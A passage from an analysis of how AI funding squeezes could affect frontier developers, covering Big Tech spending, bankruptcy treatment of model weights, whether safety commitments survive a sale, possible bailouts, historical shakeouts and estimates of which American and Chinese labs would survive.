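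Google also gets more from each model than the others do. It trains Gemini on its own chips, uses it in search, sells it through its cloud and offers it in an app with one billion users. Chip sales now contribute meaningfully to cloud revenue. Cutting back on Gemini would weaken several businesses, so Google would probably cut almost everything else first.

Microsoft has less need to be at the frontier itself. Its licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032, and its new Copilot Cowork agent lets customers switch between models from different developers. It has also released a series of cheaper models of its own, and it can make good money from these without training the most capable model. But OpenAI now provides so much of Microsoft's revenue that relying on it for technology as well is risky. If OpenAI weakened, Microsoft would have a stronger reason to train a frontier model, and plenty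 of money to do it.

Meta has to recover most of its AI spending through advertising. In the third quarter it showed 10% more ads and charged 14% more for each one, and better AI may have helped with both. But its costs are rising faster than its sales. Revenue grew 26%, while operating profit grew only about 11%, even excluding the legal settlement. Meta could probably improve its ads with smaller models. It needs a frontier model mainly for newer products such as Muse, an AI agent that carries out tasks for users. Those products depend partly on other companies, and Amazon has already blocked Muse from its shopping site. Whether Meta keeps spending therefore depends more on how strongly Zuckerberg believes in "personal superintelligence" than on the company's financial results.

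Amazon has the weakest commercial reason to train a frontier model. AWS provides 63% of Amazon's operating profit, and its Bedrock service sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The amount of data Bedrock processes grew nearly 17-fold in a year. Amazon probably earns far more from hosting these models than from its own, so it could abandon its frontier work without giving customers much reason to leave. But it would lose some bargaining power over the labs, and it might regret having nothing comparable to sell if both OpenAI and Anthropic got into trouble.

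### Could shareholders force a retreat?

Meta has faced a shareholder revolt over expensive technology before. In 2022 its shares lost almost two-thirds of their value while it spent heavily on virtual reality. That October the investment firm Altimeter published an open letter urging Meta to cut staff costs by a fifth, reduce capital spending and limit its virtual-reality investment to $5 billion a year. Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November and announced it would cut another 10,000 the following March. Its capital spending fell from about $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023.

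Shareholders got a leaner Meta, but they couldn't make Zuckerberg give up Reality Labs, the virtual reality division he cared about, even though it was the project they disliked most. It lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023, and Meta expects it to lose another $18–19 billion in 2026.

The reaction to AI spending has been similar. On 30 October 2025 Meta's shares fell more than 11% after it announced plans to spend much more. It then roughly doubled its capital spending, from $70–72 billion in 2025 to a forecast $135–145 billion in 2026. Meta again cut staff rather than capital spending, and by September its workforce was 15% smaller than a year earlier. Microsoft offered buyouts to 60,000 employees in October 2026 while still spending heavily on data centres.

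Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever on 29 October 2026, falling 12%, but the company kept its spending forecast and its plans for a significant increase in 2027. Amazon's shares fell by as much as 7% in after-hours trading the same day, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts to expect "meaningfully more" capital spending in 2027. The falls were partly a reaction to AI spending, but both companies had also reported disappointing advertising sales. Investors clearly liked Microsoft's positive cash flow, and its shares rose after it reported results. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion, though it blamed an earlier shortfall on late deliveries and said its plans hadn't changed.

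Shareholders' reactions over a few bad days are weak evidence of what they could do during a two-year slump. They would have little formal power at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, or at Alphabet, where founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin do. Nobody has such control at Amazon or Microsoft, so unhappy investors there could threaten to replace directors. A long slump would also make it more expensive for all four companies to pay employees in shares.

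Lenders have been more effective. Oracle is the only one of these companies to have promised a limit on its financing, and it did so after a downgrade, a lawsuit by bondholders and a steep fall in its share price. Lenders can stop an expansion without a majority of votes by refusing to finance it. Of the four larger companies, Amazon is the most exposed to this pressure, because it relies most on new borrowing and has the least need for its own frontier model.

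## What happens to a developer that runs out of money?

A frontier developer that runs out of money would probably shrink or change owners, and its models would probably stay in use. Someone will usually buy the weights of a competitive model, which are the numbers that encode what it has learned. Researchers can leave at any time. Computing contracts are the hardest part to transfer, because few companies want more capacity in a slump. The table lists the possible outcomes roughly in the order a company would face them.

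| Exit | Model weights | Researchers | Computing contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising money at a lower price | Stay | Some leave | Stay, perhaps on easier terms |
| Cutting training | Stay, but become outdated | Many leave | Stay, and serve customers |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Both companies can use them | Key staff join the larger company | Usually stay behind |
| Sale of the company | Go to the buyer | Go to the buyer, if they agree | Usually go to the buyer |
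| Bankruptcy | Stay or go to a bidder | Free to leave | The company can drop them |
| Public rescue | Stay | Mostly stay | Stay |

### Raising money at a lower price

OpenAI has not had to do this yet. Its autumn valuation was lower than it wanted but still well above March's.

Existing owners bear the cost of a funding round at a lower share price. If OpenAI's valuation fell to $400 billion, selling $40 billion of new shares would dilute them by 9%, about three times as much as at the autumn price. Early investors in private companies often have contracts that give them extra shares when a later round is priced lower, which shrinks the employees' stake further. Many of these investors are also entitled to get their money back from a sale before employees receive anything. If they have put in $100 billion and the company sells for $80 billion, the employees' shares are worthless. Researchers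 who see this coming can join a competitor, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce non-compete clauses.

Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, was rescued in this way in 2024. New investors put in about $80 million. Suppliers reportedly forgave around $100 million of debt and released the company from about $300 million of future spending. Stability kept its models, but several of the researchers who had created Stable Diffusion had already left, and they soon launched a competitor, Black Forest Labs.

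Borrowing is a poor alternative for a company in trouble. Yields on some bonds from the data-centre company CoreWeave approached 18% in November 2026, as Horowitz notes in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*.

### Cutting training but keeping customers

A company that can't raise enough money can save some by no longer training new models and selling only the ones it has. It keeps its weights and can use its computing contracts to serve customers, but it loses its appeal to researchers who want to work at the frontier. Its revenue may also soon fall. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest models, so a developer in its position might have only a few good quarters before customers left. It could then build its products on another company's open-weight model, which would preserve the business but end its frontier programme.

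### Selling a licence and losing the staff

In a licence-and-hire deal, a larger company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key people without buying the company. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in March 2024. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, but its chatbot, Pi, made little money. Microsoft hired two of the three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the 70 or so employees. It reportedly paid about $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection's investors got their money back with a modest profit.

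Inflection kept Pi and its weights and began selling customised models to businesses. It had planned to train on 22,000 Nvidia chips, but by October 2024 it was selling a system that ran on Intel's chips, and its new chief executive soon said that it had stopped competing to build the next generation of models. Its safety commitments remained in place after it stopped frontier work. It had joined the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023, and two months after the Microsoft deal it promised at a summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve companies' published frameworks in 2025, and Inflection's wasn't among them. By then, most of the people who had worked at Inflection under the 2023 commitments were at Microsoft and followed its rules.

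Google's deal with Character.AI followed in August 2024. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion, much of it to buy out investors, for a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's models. It also hired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and around 30 of about 130 employees. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini. Character.AI kept its app but largely gave up training large models from scratch and switched to open-weight models.

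Character.AI hadn't joined either set of voluntary commitments, so it had no frontier safety promise to pass on. It did have serious safety problems, and families sued over harm to teenagers who had used its chatbots, including one who died by suicide. They also sued Google, although it had taken a licence instead of buying the company. A judge allowed claims against Google to proceed in May 2025, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

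In July 2025 OpenAI's planned $3 billion purchase of Windsurf, which made software for programmers, fell through. One reported obstacle was that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI could have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. Google then paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired Windsurf's chief executive and about 40 others. Within days another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company and took on its customers and remaining staff. Windsurf had begun training its own coding models, and Cognition continued the series. These weren't frontier models, so the deals didn't affect any frontier safety framework.

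A deal like these would be much harder for OpenAI or Anthropic. Each has promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and if the researchers left with a copy of the weights, the company would still owe that money and be less able to pay it. Creditors could also challenge the deal. US bankruptcy law lets a court undo a transfer made in the two years before a bankruptcy if the company was insolvent and received too little in return. The company would have to pay creditors before investors, so its investors would have less reason to agree than Inflection's did.

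### Selling the company, and who could buy it

A buyer that takes over the whole company gets its model weights, contracts and debts. SpaceX acquired xAI this way, although Musk controlled both companies. A buyer can instead take selected assets and leave unwanted computing contracts behind, but suppliers would probably sue unless the sale went through bankruptcy.

Merger law limits who can buy a failing developer. Companies must generally notify the US government of acquisitions worth more than about $134 million and then wait 30 days, or 15 in most bankruptcy sales. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information. Non-exclusive licences don't usually require notification, which helps explain why Microsoft and Google chose them.

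Regulators measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. If five developers had shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5, the total would be 2,850. If the second-largest then bought the third-largest, the total would rise by 900 (2 × 30 × 15). Under guidelines adopted in 2023, regulators presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the total by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. In this example, only a merger of the two smallest developers would avoid that presumption.

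Google would therefore have trouble buying OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, whose own models are much less popular, would have a better case for buying Anthropic, but regulators could object that Amazon might then treat other developers worse on its cloud. The companies could argue that the developer would fail without the sale, but they would normally have to show that it could not pay its bills, could not reorganise in bankruptcy, and had looked in good faith for a buyer that would do less harm to competition.

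Regulators have also begun to look at licence-and-hire deals. In September 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger, but cleared the deal. In January 2026 the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said his agency would examine whether companies were using such deals to avoid review.

### Model weights in a bankruptcy court

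A large developer would probably file under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. Creditors have to stop collecting old debts in the meantime. The developer would still need money for staff and chips, and in a funding squeeze the most likely lenders would be a supplier or a company hoping to buy the developer.

Chapter 11 bankruptcy can free a developer from take-or-pay commitments. The law firm Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* explains that a bankrupt company can generally keep the contracts it wants and reject the rest, including those for computing. The supplier can then claim damages, but it usually has to share whatever money is left with other unsecured creditors. If Anthropic went bankrupt, it could escape its minimum payments to Amazon this way. This gives suppliers a reason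 to accept lower payments before a customer files for bankruptcy. Better-funded developers could then rent or buy the unwanted capacity. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* suggests they might get it for "cents on the dollar".

The developer's weights would be among the assets available to creditors. Baker Donelson says that weights are usually protected, if at all, as trade secrets, and a company can claim that protection only if it has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. A developer that had cut its security staff to save money might struggle to prove that it had done so, and its weights would also be easier to steal.

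Courts have barely dealt with these questions. Another law firm's guide, Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), found virtually no relevant bankruptcy cases. The software company Builder.ai entered bankruptcy in June 2025, but its case mostly concerned alleged fraud.

OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models, so they have a clearer claim to their weights than a start-up that adapted someone else's. But they license some of their training data. A bankrupt company generally can't transfer a non-exclusive copyright licence without the owner's consent, and in some courts it needs that consent even to keep one. According to Morgan Lewis, this stricter rule applies in the federal appeal circuits covering California and Delaware, the state where both companies are incorporated. Publishers could therefore demand new payments before a developer or its buyer used their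 text again. Nobody knows whether this would affect weights already trained on it.

A court can approve a sale "free and clear", so the buyer gets the assets without most of the old debts. Bidders would have to act quickly, because the weights would lose value each time a competitor released a new model or an engineer left.

### What Microsoft would keep if OpenAI failed

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI shrank from about 27% in October 2025 to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). The stake is worth about $300 billion at the autumn valuation, but shareholders are paid last in a bankruptcy, so Microsoft could lose all of it.

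Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology would probably survive if OpenAI ran out of money. Microsoft (2025) announced that its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032. These rights covered the models' weights, architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning them. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end in 2030 or when an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has developed artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. The companies changed their agreement in April 2026, and Microsoft (2026) says the licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, while Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI.

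If OpenAI rejected the licence in bankruptcy, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code would let Microsoft keep using the technology as long as it paid any royalties it owed. The section covers trade secrets, so Baker Donelson thinks it would probably apply to weights. A sale wouldn't normally remove these rights either, because a company generally can't sell intellectual property free of an existing licence if the licensee objects, according to training material from the American Bankruptcy Institute. Anyone who bought OpenAI's weights would therefore have to share them with Microsoft until the end of 2032, and would probably pay less for them.

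Section 365(n) preserves only the rights that existed when the bankruptcy began. OpenAI would not have to give Microsoft new models or help it run the old ones, so Microsoft would need researchers to stay at the frontier. It could probably hire many from OpenAI. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft.

Microsoft would also be a major creditor. OpenAI owed it $7.2 billion at the end of September 2026, and in 2025 agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. If OpenAI rejected that contract, Microsoft's claim for damages could give it considerable influence over any reorganisation. Microsoft has little left to contribute under its existing $13 billion funding commitment, of which it had paid $11.8 billion by March 2026, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026).

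### Do safety promises bind a buyer?

A developer's safety commitments mostly don't survive its sale. A buyer of the whole company also takes on its contracts, which could include the safety commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025. But the new owner can usually rewrite a voluntary safety framework, just as the old one could. A buyer of only the model weights isn't normally bound by the seller's promises unless the sale agreement includes them.

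Bankruptcy law protects privacy promises more than safety promises. If a company has promised not to transfer personal data, a court must appoint an ombudsman and consider whether selling the data would break other laws before approving the sale. These rules shaped the 2025 sale of 23andMe, a genetic-testing company with data on millions of customers. The court considered only the formal privacy policy in force when the company filed for bankruptcy, not everything it had said on its website. No equivalent rule covers safety frameworks, so a ChatGPT user's conversations might have more protection in a sale than OpenAI's promise to test its models for dangerous capabilities.

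A seller could insist that the buyer follow its framework, and courts can approve a lower offer that is better in other ways, but creditors would probably fight a large discount. OpenAI's non-profit foundation, which appoints the company's board, might argue for a more careful buyer, but a reorganisation that cancelled the old shares could also end the foundation's control.

A developer in bankruptcy would still have to obey state law, and California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026. Google, Microsoft or Amazon would have to apply its own framework to any models it acquired. But the law defines a frontier developer as a company that trains frontier models, so a buyer that had never trained one might argue that it could run OpenAI's models without following any framework.

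### Would the government step in?

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company wanted banks, private investors and the federal government to help finance its infrastructure. She spoke of a federal "backstop" or "guarantee", meaning the government would repay lenders if OpenAI couldn't. Such a guarantee would have lowered OpenAI's interest costs while it was still financially healthy, but critics took her remarks as a request for a bailout. Friar soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that her wording had "muddied the point", according to Storyboard18.

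David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout. According to Newsio's *Trump AI czar Sacks says no federal bailout for AI* (2025), he said the United States had at least five major frontier developers and "If one fails, others will take its place." Other officials said a backstop was not under consideration, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported.

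Sacks was probably right that OpenAI's customers could find other models. His argument is weaker for OpenAI's suppliers and lenders, who could not quickly replace a customer that large. It also leaves out national security. Semafor's *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who argued that bailouts are a natural result of treating the AI race with China as existential.

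The administration has since become much more willing to own parts of companies. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The following month Altman was reported to have discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI, which Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* describes as part of a fund to share AI's gains with the public. Donated shares would bring OpenAI no cash, but they would give the government a financial reason to keep it in business.

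By late 2026 the government held stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. By February it had committed only about $10 billion to such stakes, mostly to the chipmaker Intel. That would cover less than three months of OpenAI's 2026 cash burn. The administration made these investments without asking Congress, but paying OpenAI's bills for a year that way would be much harder.

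Congress would be reluctant to bail out a developer. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded details of any plans to support OpenAI with public money. House progressives have since drafted a resolution against bailing out AI companies or their lenders, though they had not introduced it when Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reported on it in October 2026. Some conservatives agree. Horowitz, writing for the right-wing Blaze Media, compares the government's support for AI with the bank rescues of 2008.

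Governments are more likely to help indirectly. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer) calls easier permits for data centres and limits on developers' liability for cyberattacks a "covert" bailout. These measures could reduce future costs and reassure investors, but they wouldn't pay current computing bills, so a developer already out of cash would still need help from a supplier, a buyer or a bankruptcy court.

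## Would a shakeout leave fewer frontier developers?

A shakeout, in which many firms fail, merge or stop making the product, would probably leave fewer frontier developers in the United States, but only if the funding squeeze were long and AI sales also fell. All five leading American programmes could probably survive Scenarios A and B, but only two to four would remain after Scenario C. China has about eight more developers that are slightly less advanced, and at least half of them should survive even Scenario C.

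### Why shakeouts usually concentrate an industry

The United States had 272 car makers in 1909 and nine in 1941, by the economist Steven Klepper's count. His explanation was that a large firm can spread the cost of research over more sales, so it can afford more research than a small one and gradually pulls ahead. AI developers have the same advantage of size, because a model costs as much to train for one million customers as for 100 million. If developers shared the market equally and had no other income, the number that could break even would be:

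Developers = industry revenue after the cost of serving customers ÷ yearly cost of one frontier programme

Suppose the industry has $120 billion a year left after serving its customers, and a frontier programme costs $30 billion a year. Four developers can break even. If the $120 billion falls by a third, to $80 billion, only two can.

A growing market doesn't necessarily make room for more firms. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that where companies win customers by spending more on research, the leaders spend even more as the market grows, so the cost of competing rises with sales. OpenAI's plans fit this pattern, since it expects its revenue to grow almost tenfold by 2030 and its spending over that period to exceed its revenue.

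Lenders add to the advantage of financially strong companies. The clearest case in 2026 is the neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) argues that lenders now ask whether a borrower could repay them from something other than renting out computing. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, could not, and its unsecured debt fell below 80 cents on the dollar in the autumn. Companies with good credit ratings could still borrow cheaply. Industry executives expect only seven to 10 of the hundreds of neoclouds to survive, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Bounce Overnight After Brutal Week*. The research firm Gartner expects 80% of independent neoclouds to close by the end of the decade.

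Those forecasts concern the neoclouds that rent computing capacity to developers, and CoreWeave's chief executive called the market "irrational". But if many neoclouds did fail, a developer that still had cash could buy their chips and powered sites and train its next model more cheaply than a rival committed to the old prices.

### Telecoms and internet firms after 2000

In the late 1990s telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko told Transformer that they believed internet traffic was growing tenfold each year when it was only doubling. By July 2002 the American industry had lost about 500,000 jobs and $2 trillion of market value, according to the head of its regulator.

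Few of the big telecom networks disappeared through bankruptcy. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 with about $41 billion of debt and emerged in 2004 as MCI, with less than $6 billion of debt and its network still running. It stayed independent until Verizon bought it in 2006, a few months after SBC bought AT&T for $16 billion. Much like Google or Microsoft today, both buyers had steady income from another business, which in their case was local phone service.

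Survivors did buy assets cheaply. Level 3, a fibre company, raised $500 million in July 2002 from investors including Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, and soon bought most of a bankrupt competitor, Genuity. In 2011 it bought Global Crossing, which had gone bankrupt in 2002. But low prices also let newcomers enter the market. In 2005 the Indian company VSNL paid $130 million for an undersea cable network that had cost its American owner, Tyco, billions to build.

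Internet companies survived more often than the crash's reputation suggests. The economists Brent Goldfarb, David Kirsch and David Miller found that 48% of the start-ups they studied lasted at least five years, a survival rate no worse than in other young industries.

A well-timed bond sale may have saved Amazon. In February 2000, about a month before the Nasdaq peaked, it sold €690 million (about $680 million) of convertible bonds. Its share price then fell by more than 90%. At the end of 2001 it had $997 million in cash and securities. Without the bonds it would have had about $320 million, less than the roughly $445 million it owed its suppliers. In 2002 Amazon took in $135 million more than it spent, but it might not have lasted that long if it had waited a few months to borrow. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 was similarly well timed, while OpenAI has postponed its own.

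### Memory chips

About twenty companies made DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in the mid-1990s. By the end of 2013, three of them made around 90% of it: Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. New factories cost billions of dollars, and one company's chips could easily replace another's. So when prices fell, makers kept their factories running as long as sales covered day-to-day costs, which pushed prices down further.

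Germany's Qimonda filed for insolvency in January 2009. Texas Instruments bought equipment from its Virginia factory for $172.5 million and used it to make a different kind of chip, which took that capacity out of the memory industry. Japan's last big memory maker, Elpida, received ¥30 billion of public money in 2009 but went bankrupt in February 2012, owing about $5.5 billion. Micron bought it for about $2.5 billion, roughly doubling Micron's market share.

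Hynix, as SK Hynix was then called, nearly failed as well. In 2001 its creditors, some of them state-owned banks, began a rescue that included swapping debt for shares. The United States and the European Union judged the help an unfair subsidy and put duties on its chips. The company still became one of the three leaders, although anyone picking survivors by their finances in 2001 would have ruled it out.

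This history is a better guide to how concentrated the AI industry might become than to how quickly that would happen. The number of memory makers fell from twenty to three over almost two decades and several slumps, while Scenario C lasts only two years. AI models also differ from one another more than memory chips do. But many customers can now switch models easily, and developers in both China and the United States are cutting prices, so the two industries are becoming more alike.

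### What could bring in new developers

A shakeout would most obviously help newcomers if it made computing cheaper, because they could rent a bankrupt company's chips instead of buying their own. So far, chips have become more expensive to rent. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that the rent for Nvidia's H200 chip rose by 143% from January to late October 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites the same data provider but gives the rise as 160%. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that even after the November sell-off, the newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour, up 4.7% in a week.

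Rents could still fall sharply in a squeeze. Data centres outside China should add about 51 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, roughly double the 2026 figure, according to The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans*. If that capacity arrived while developers were cutting back, owners would have to compete for tenants. Cheap capacity wouldn't last as long as it did with fibre, though. Underground cable ducts last for decades, while a Harvard economist told Transformer that an AI data centre may have a useful life of only three to five years.

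Researchers leaving the big companies are already starting new laboratories. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites figures from The Economist showing that investors put $23 billion into 29 of them in two years. That is about half of what OpenAI expects to burn in 2026 alone. Dina's *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (2026) reported that two former Anthropic researchers raised $200 million for their start-up, Mirendil, in June. The November sell-off did not stop this fundraising. UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion* reported that Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, had just raised that sum for his 43-person start-up, Discovery Loop.

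At $9.52 per chip per hour, Discovery Loop's entire $1.2 billion would rent 100,000 B200 chips for about seven weeks. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised $8 billion, which would cover almost a year if none of it had been spent. Halving the rent would double those times. But established developers could also rent at the lower price and train larger models, so cheaper computing would help a newcomer match existing frontier models more than it would help it match their successors.

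Open-weight models let a newcomer start from something nearly as good as the best closed models. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about three months on average. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it claimed that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on some advanced tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Moonshot AI plans Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

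These models also take sales from developers that charge for closed ones. Free models account for more than a third of the AI text that businesses process, up from 23% a year earlier, according to a survey of 200 companies cited by Bloomberg Opinion (2026). They therefore make it easier to start an AI company but harder to pay for a frontier programme. A company that adapts Kimi K3 isn't a frontier developer until it can train a comparable model itself. If Moonshot stopped releasing new models, that company would have to find another supplier.

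### China's developers, and Mistral

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can pay for AI with money from their older businesses, as Google does. Alibaba's net profit tripled to 64.4 billion yuan (about $9.7 billion) in the quarter to September, according to City News Service's *Global Tech Selloff Snares Chinese Stocks Amid Doubts About the AI Boom*. Profit overstates the cash Alibaba has to spend. A year earlier, its free cash flow was negative 21.8 billion yuan, though it held about $80 billion in cash and liquid investments at the time. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, publishes no full accounts, but Bloomberg reported in late 2025 that it was on course to make about $50 billion in profit that year. Tencent has its games and payments businesses. Xiaomi, which also develops competitive models, sells phones and cars.

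DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax have no such business behind them, but they need far less money than the American labs. Z.AI and MiniMax together spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) over three years, nearly half of it to rent computing power, according to Business Standard's *Two more Chinese AI players prepare for IPOs*. OpenAI spent about $1.6 billion each week in 2026.

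DeepSeek relied on money from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his hedge fund until June 2026, when it raised $7.4 billion. Liang put in 20 billion yuan, about two-fifths of the total, according to The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek to raise fresh capital at US$74 billion valuation* (2026). Most other investors accepted a five-year lock-up and no votes, so they can't force him to cut research. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reported that only China's state AI fund kept its votes. In October DeepSeek raised another $15 billion, almost twice its initial target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). If investors have paid in full, the two rounds could fund $11 billion of spending a year for two years without any revenue.

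Z.AI raised about $5 billion in September. It lost HK$1.17 billion (about $150 million) in the second quarter, according to *Z.AI Aktie* (2026), so the new money could cover two years of losses even at four times that rate. MiniMax has less to fall back on. In July it was raising $2 billion to spend more on computing, according to *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure* (Hsiao, 2026). That would have covered about three years of losses at its 2025 rate, but its costs are rising.

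Moonshot is the hardest to assess because its cash balance isn't public. Its last private round valued it at $50 billion, and it expected annualised revenue to reach $2 billion by December, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. It hopes to raise up to $5 billion by listing in early 2027, but Scenario B or C would prevent the listing. Chinese regulators have reportedly opened a data-security investigation into Moonshot and DeepSeek, after Anthropic accused the two companies of routing sensitive data through Claude (The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms fall on report of DeepSeek, Moonshot probe*).

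Shares in the Chinese AI developers Z.AI and MiniMax did collapse in autumn 2026, though much of the fall came earlier. MiniMax listed in January at HK$165 a share and reached a record close of HK$1,238 in March, according to *MiniMax Aktie mit Kursexplosion* (2026). By October it had dropped below its listing price. Z.AI peaked in June and had fallen 87% by 1 December. In October Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing* put their combined loss of value at $150 billion and attributed it to price cuts, competition and the prospect of rival listings. On 20 November, during the global sell-off, Z.AI lost another 7.2% and MiniMax 10.8%, but Alibaba gained 3.5%.

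MiniMax's shares then rose 19% on 3 December as users praised early versions of its new model, M4 (Leung, 2026, *MiniMax surges 19% on new model buzz, Hong Kong stocks slip*). The next day they rose by as much as 48%, which still left them 84% below their record high.

Since the fall, companies have to give up more ownership to raise the same amount. Z.AI was worth about $24 billion on 1 December, and raising another $5 billion at that value would dilute existing owners by about 17%. Developers can still raise money, though. DeepSeek completed its largest round in the same month that MiniMax fell below its listing price. A Bank of America analyst, quoted in a Bloomberg report that Mint republished, expected China's 10-plus labs to consolidate eventually but said it was hard to tell which would drop out first.

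Cheap Nvidia chips would help Chinese developers less than American ones because US export rules restrict what Chinese companies can buy. Some rent Nvidia chips abroad instead, and US lawmakers want to stop that too. MiniMax designed M4 to run on chips from Huawei and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, according to The Standard's *MiniMax jumps fourfold on 'most intelligent model', M4 debut*. A chip shortage could end a Chinese developer's frontier programme even if the company still had plenty of money.

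Europe's best-known developer, Mistral, works on a much smaller scale. The Paris company raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, which is about what OpenAI spends in nine days. Of that, €1.3 billion came from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Mistral could survive a squeeze by selling to European governments and companies that want a local supplier, but its models aren't close enough to the leading ones for it to count as a frontier developer here.

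### How many would be left

The tally starts with five American programmes and leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which can afford to train frontier models but rely mainly on other developers for the best ones. "Stays" means a programme keeps training models nearly as capable as the best in its country. High confidence means funding decides the result by a wide margin, medium confidence means the result depends on estimates or suppliers, and low confidence means it could easily go the other way.

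| Programme | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Stays, high | Stays, high | Stays, high |
| Anthropic | Stays, high | Stays, high | Stays, medium |
| Meta | Stays, high | Stays, medium | Stays, low |
| OpenAI | Stays, medium | Stays, medium | Goes, medium |
| xAI | Stays, medium | Stays, low | Goes, medium |
| Microsoft | Not counted | Not counted | Joins, low |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent (each) | Stays, high | Stays, high | Stays, medium |
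| DeepSeek | Stays, high | Stays, medium | Stays, medium |
| Xiaomi | Stays, medium | Stays, medium | Stays, low |
| Z.AI | Stays, medium | Stays, medium | Stays, low |
| Moonshot | Stays, medium | Stays, medium | Goes, low |
| MiniMax | Stays, medium | Stays, low | Goes, low |

OpenAI's place is less secure than it looked in the third quarter. The Wall Street Journal reported in December that its revenue had barely grown since the end of September, partly because its latest model had disappointed customers (Gosenheimer (2026), in *MÄRKTE ASIEN/Abwärts*). That makes its forecast of $105 billion in 2027 much harder to reach. In Scenario A, OpenAI could still sell shares, but it would probably also have to slow its expansion.

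Microsoft is added to the table in Scenario C because it could continue OpenAI's work with the models it has licensed and the researchers it hired. OpenAI could therefore fail without the United States losing a frontier programme. Meta could afford to continue if it stopped expanding, but whether it did would depend on Mark Zuckerberg's patience. The table includes no new laboratories because newcomers couldn't raise money during Scenarios B or C and would more likely arrive afterwards.

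The next table adds up the programmes that remain. The ranges show how the totals change if some or all of the low-confidence entries are wrong.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 5 | 5 (4–5) | 4 (2–4) |
| Chinese | 8 | 8 (7–8) | 6 (4–8) |
| Both | 13 | 13 (11–13) | 10 (6–12) |

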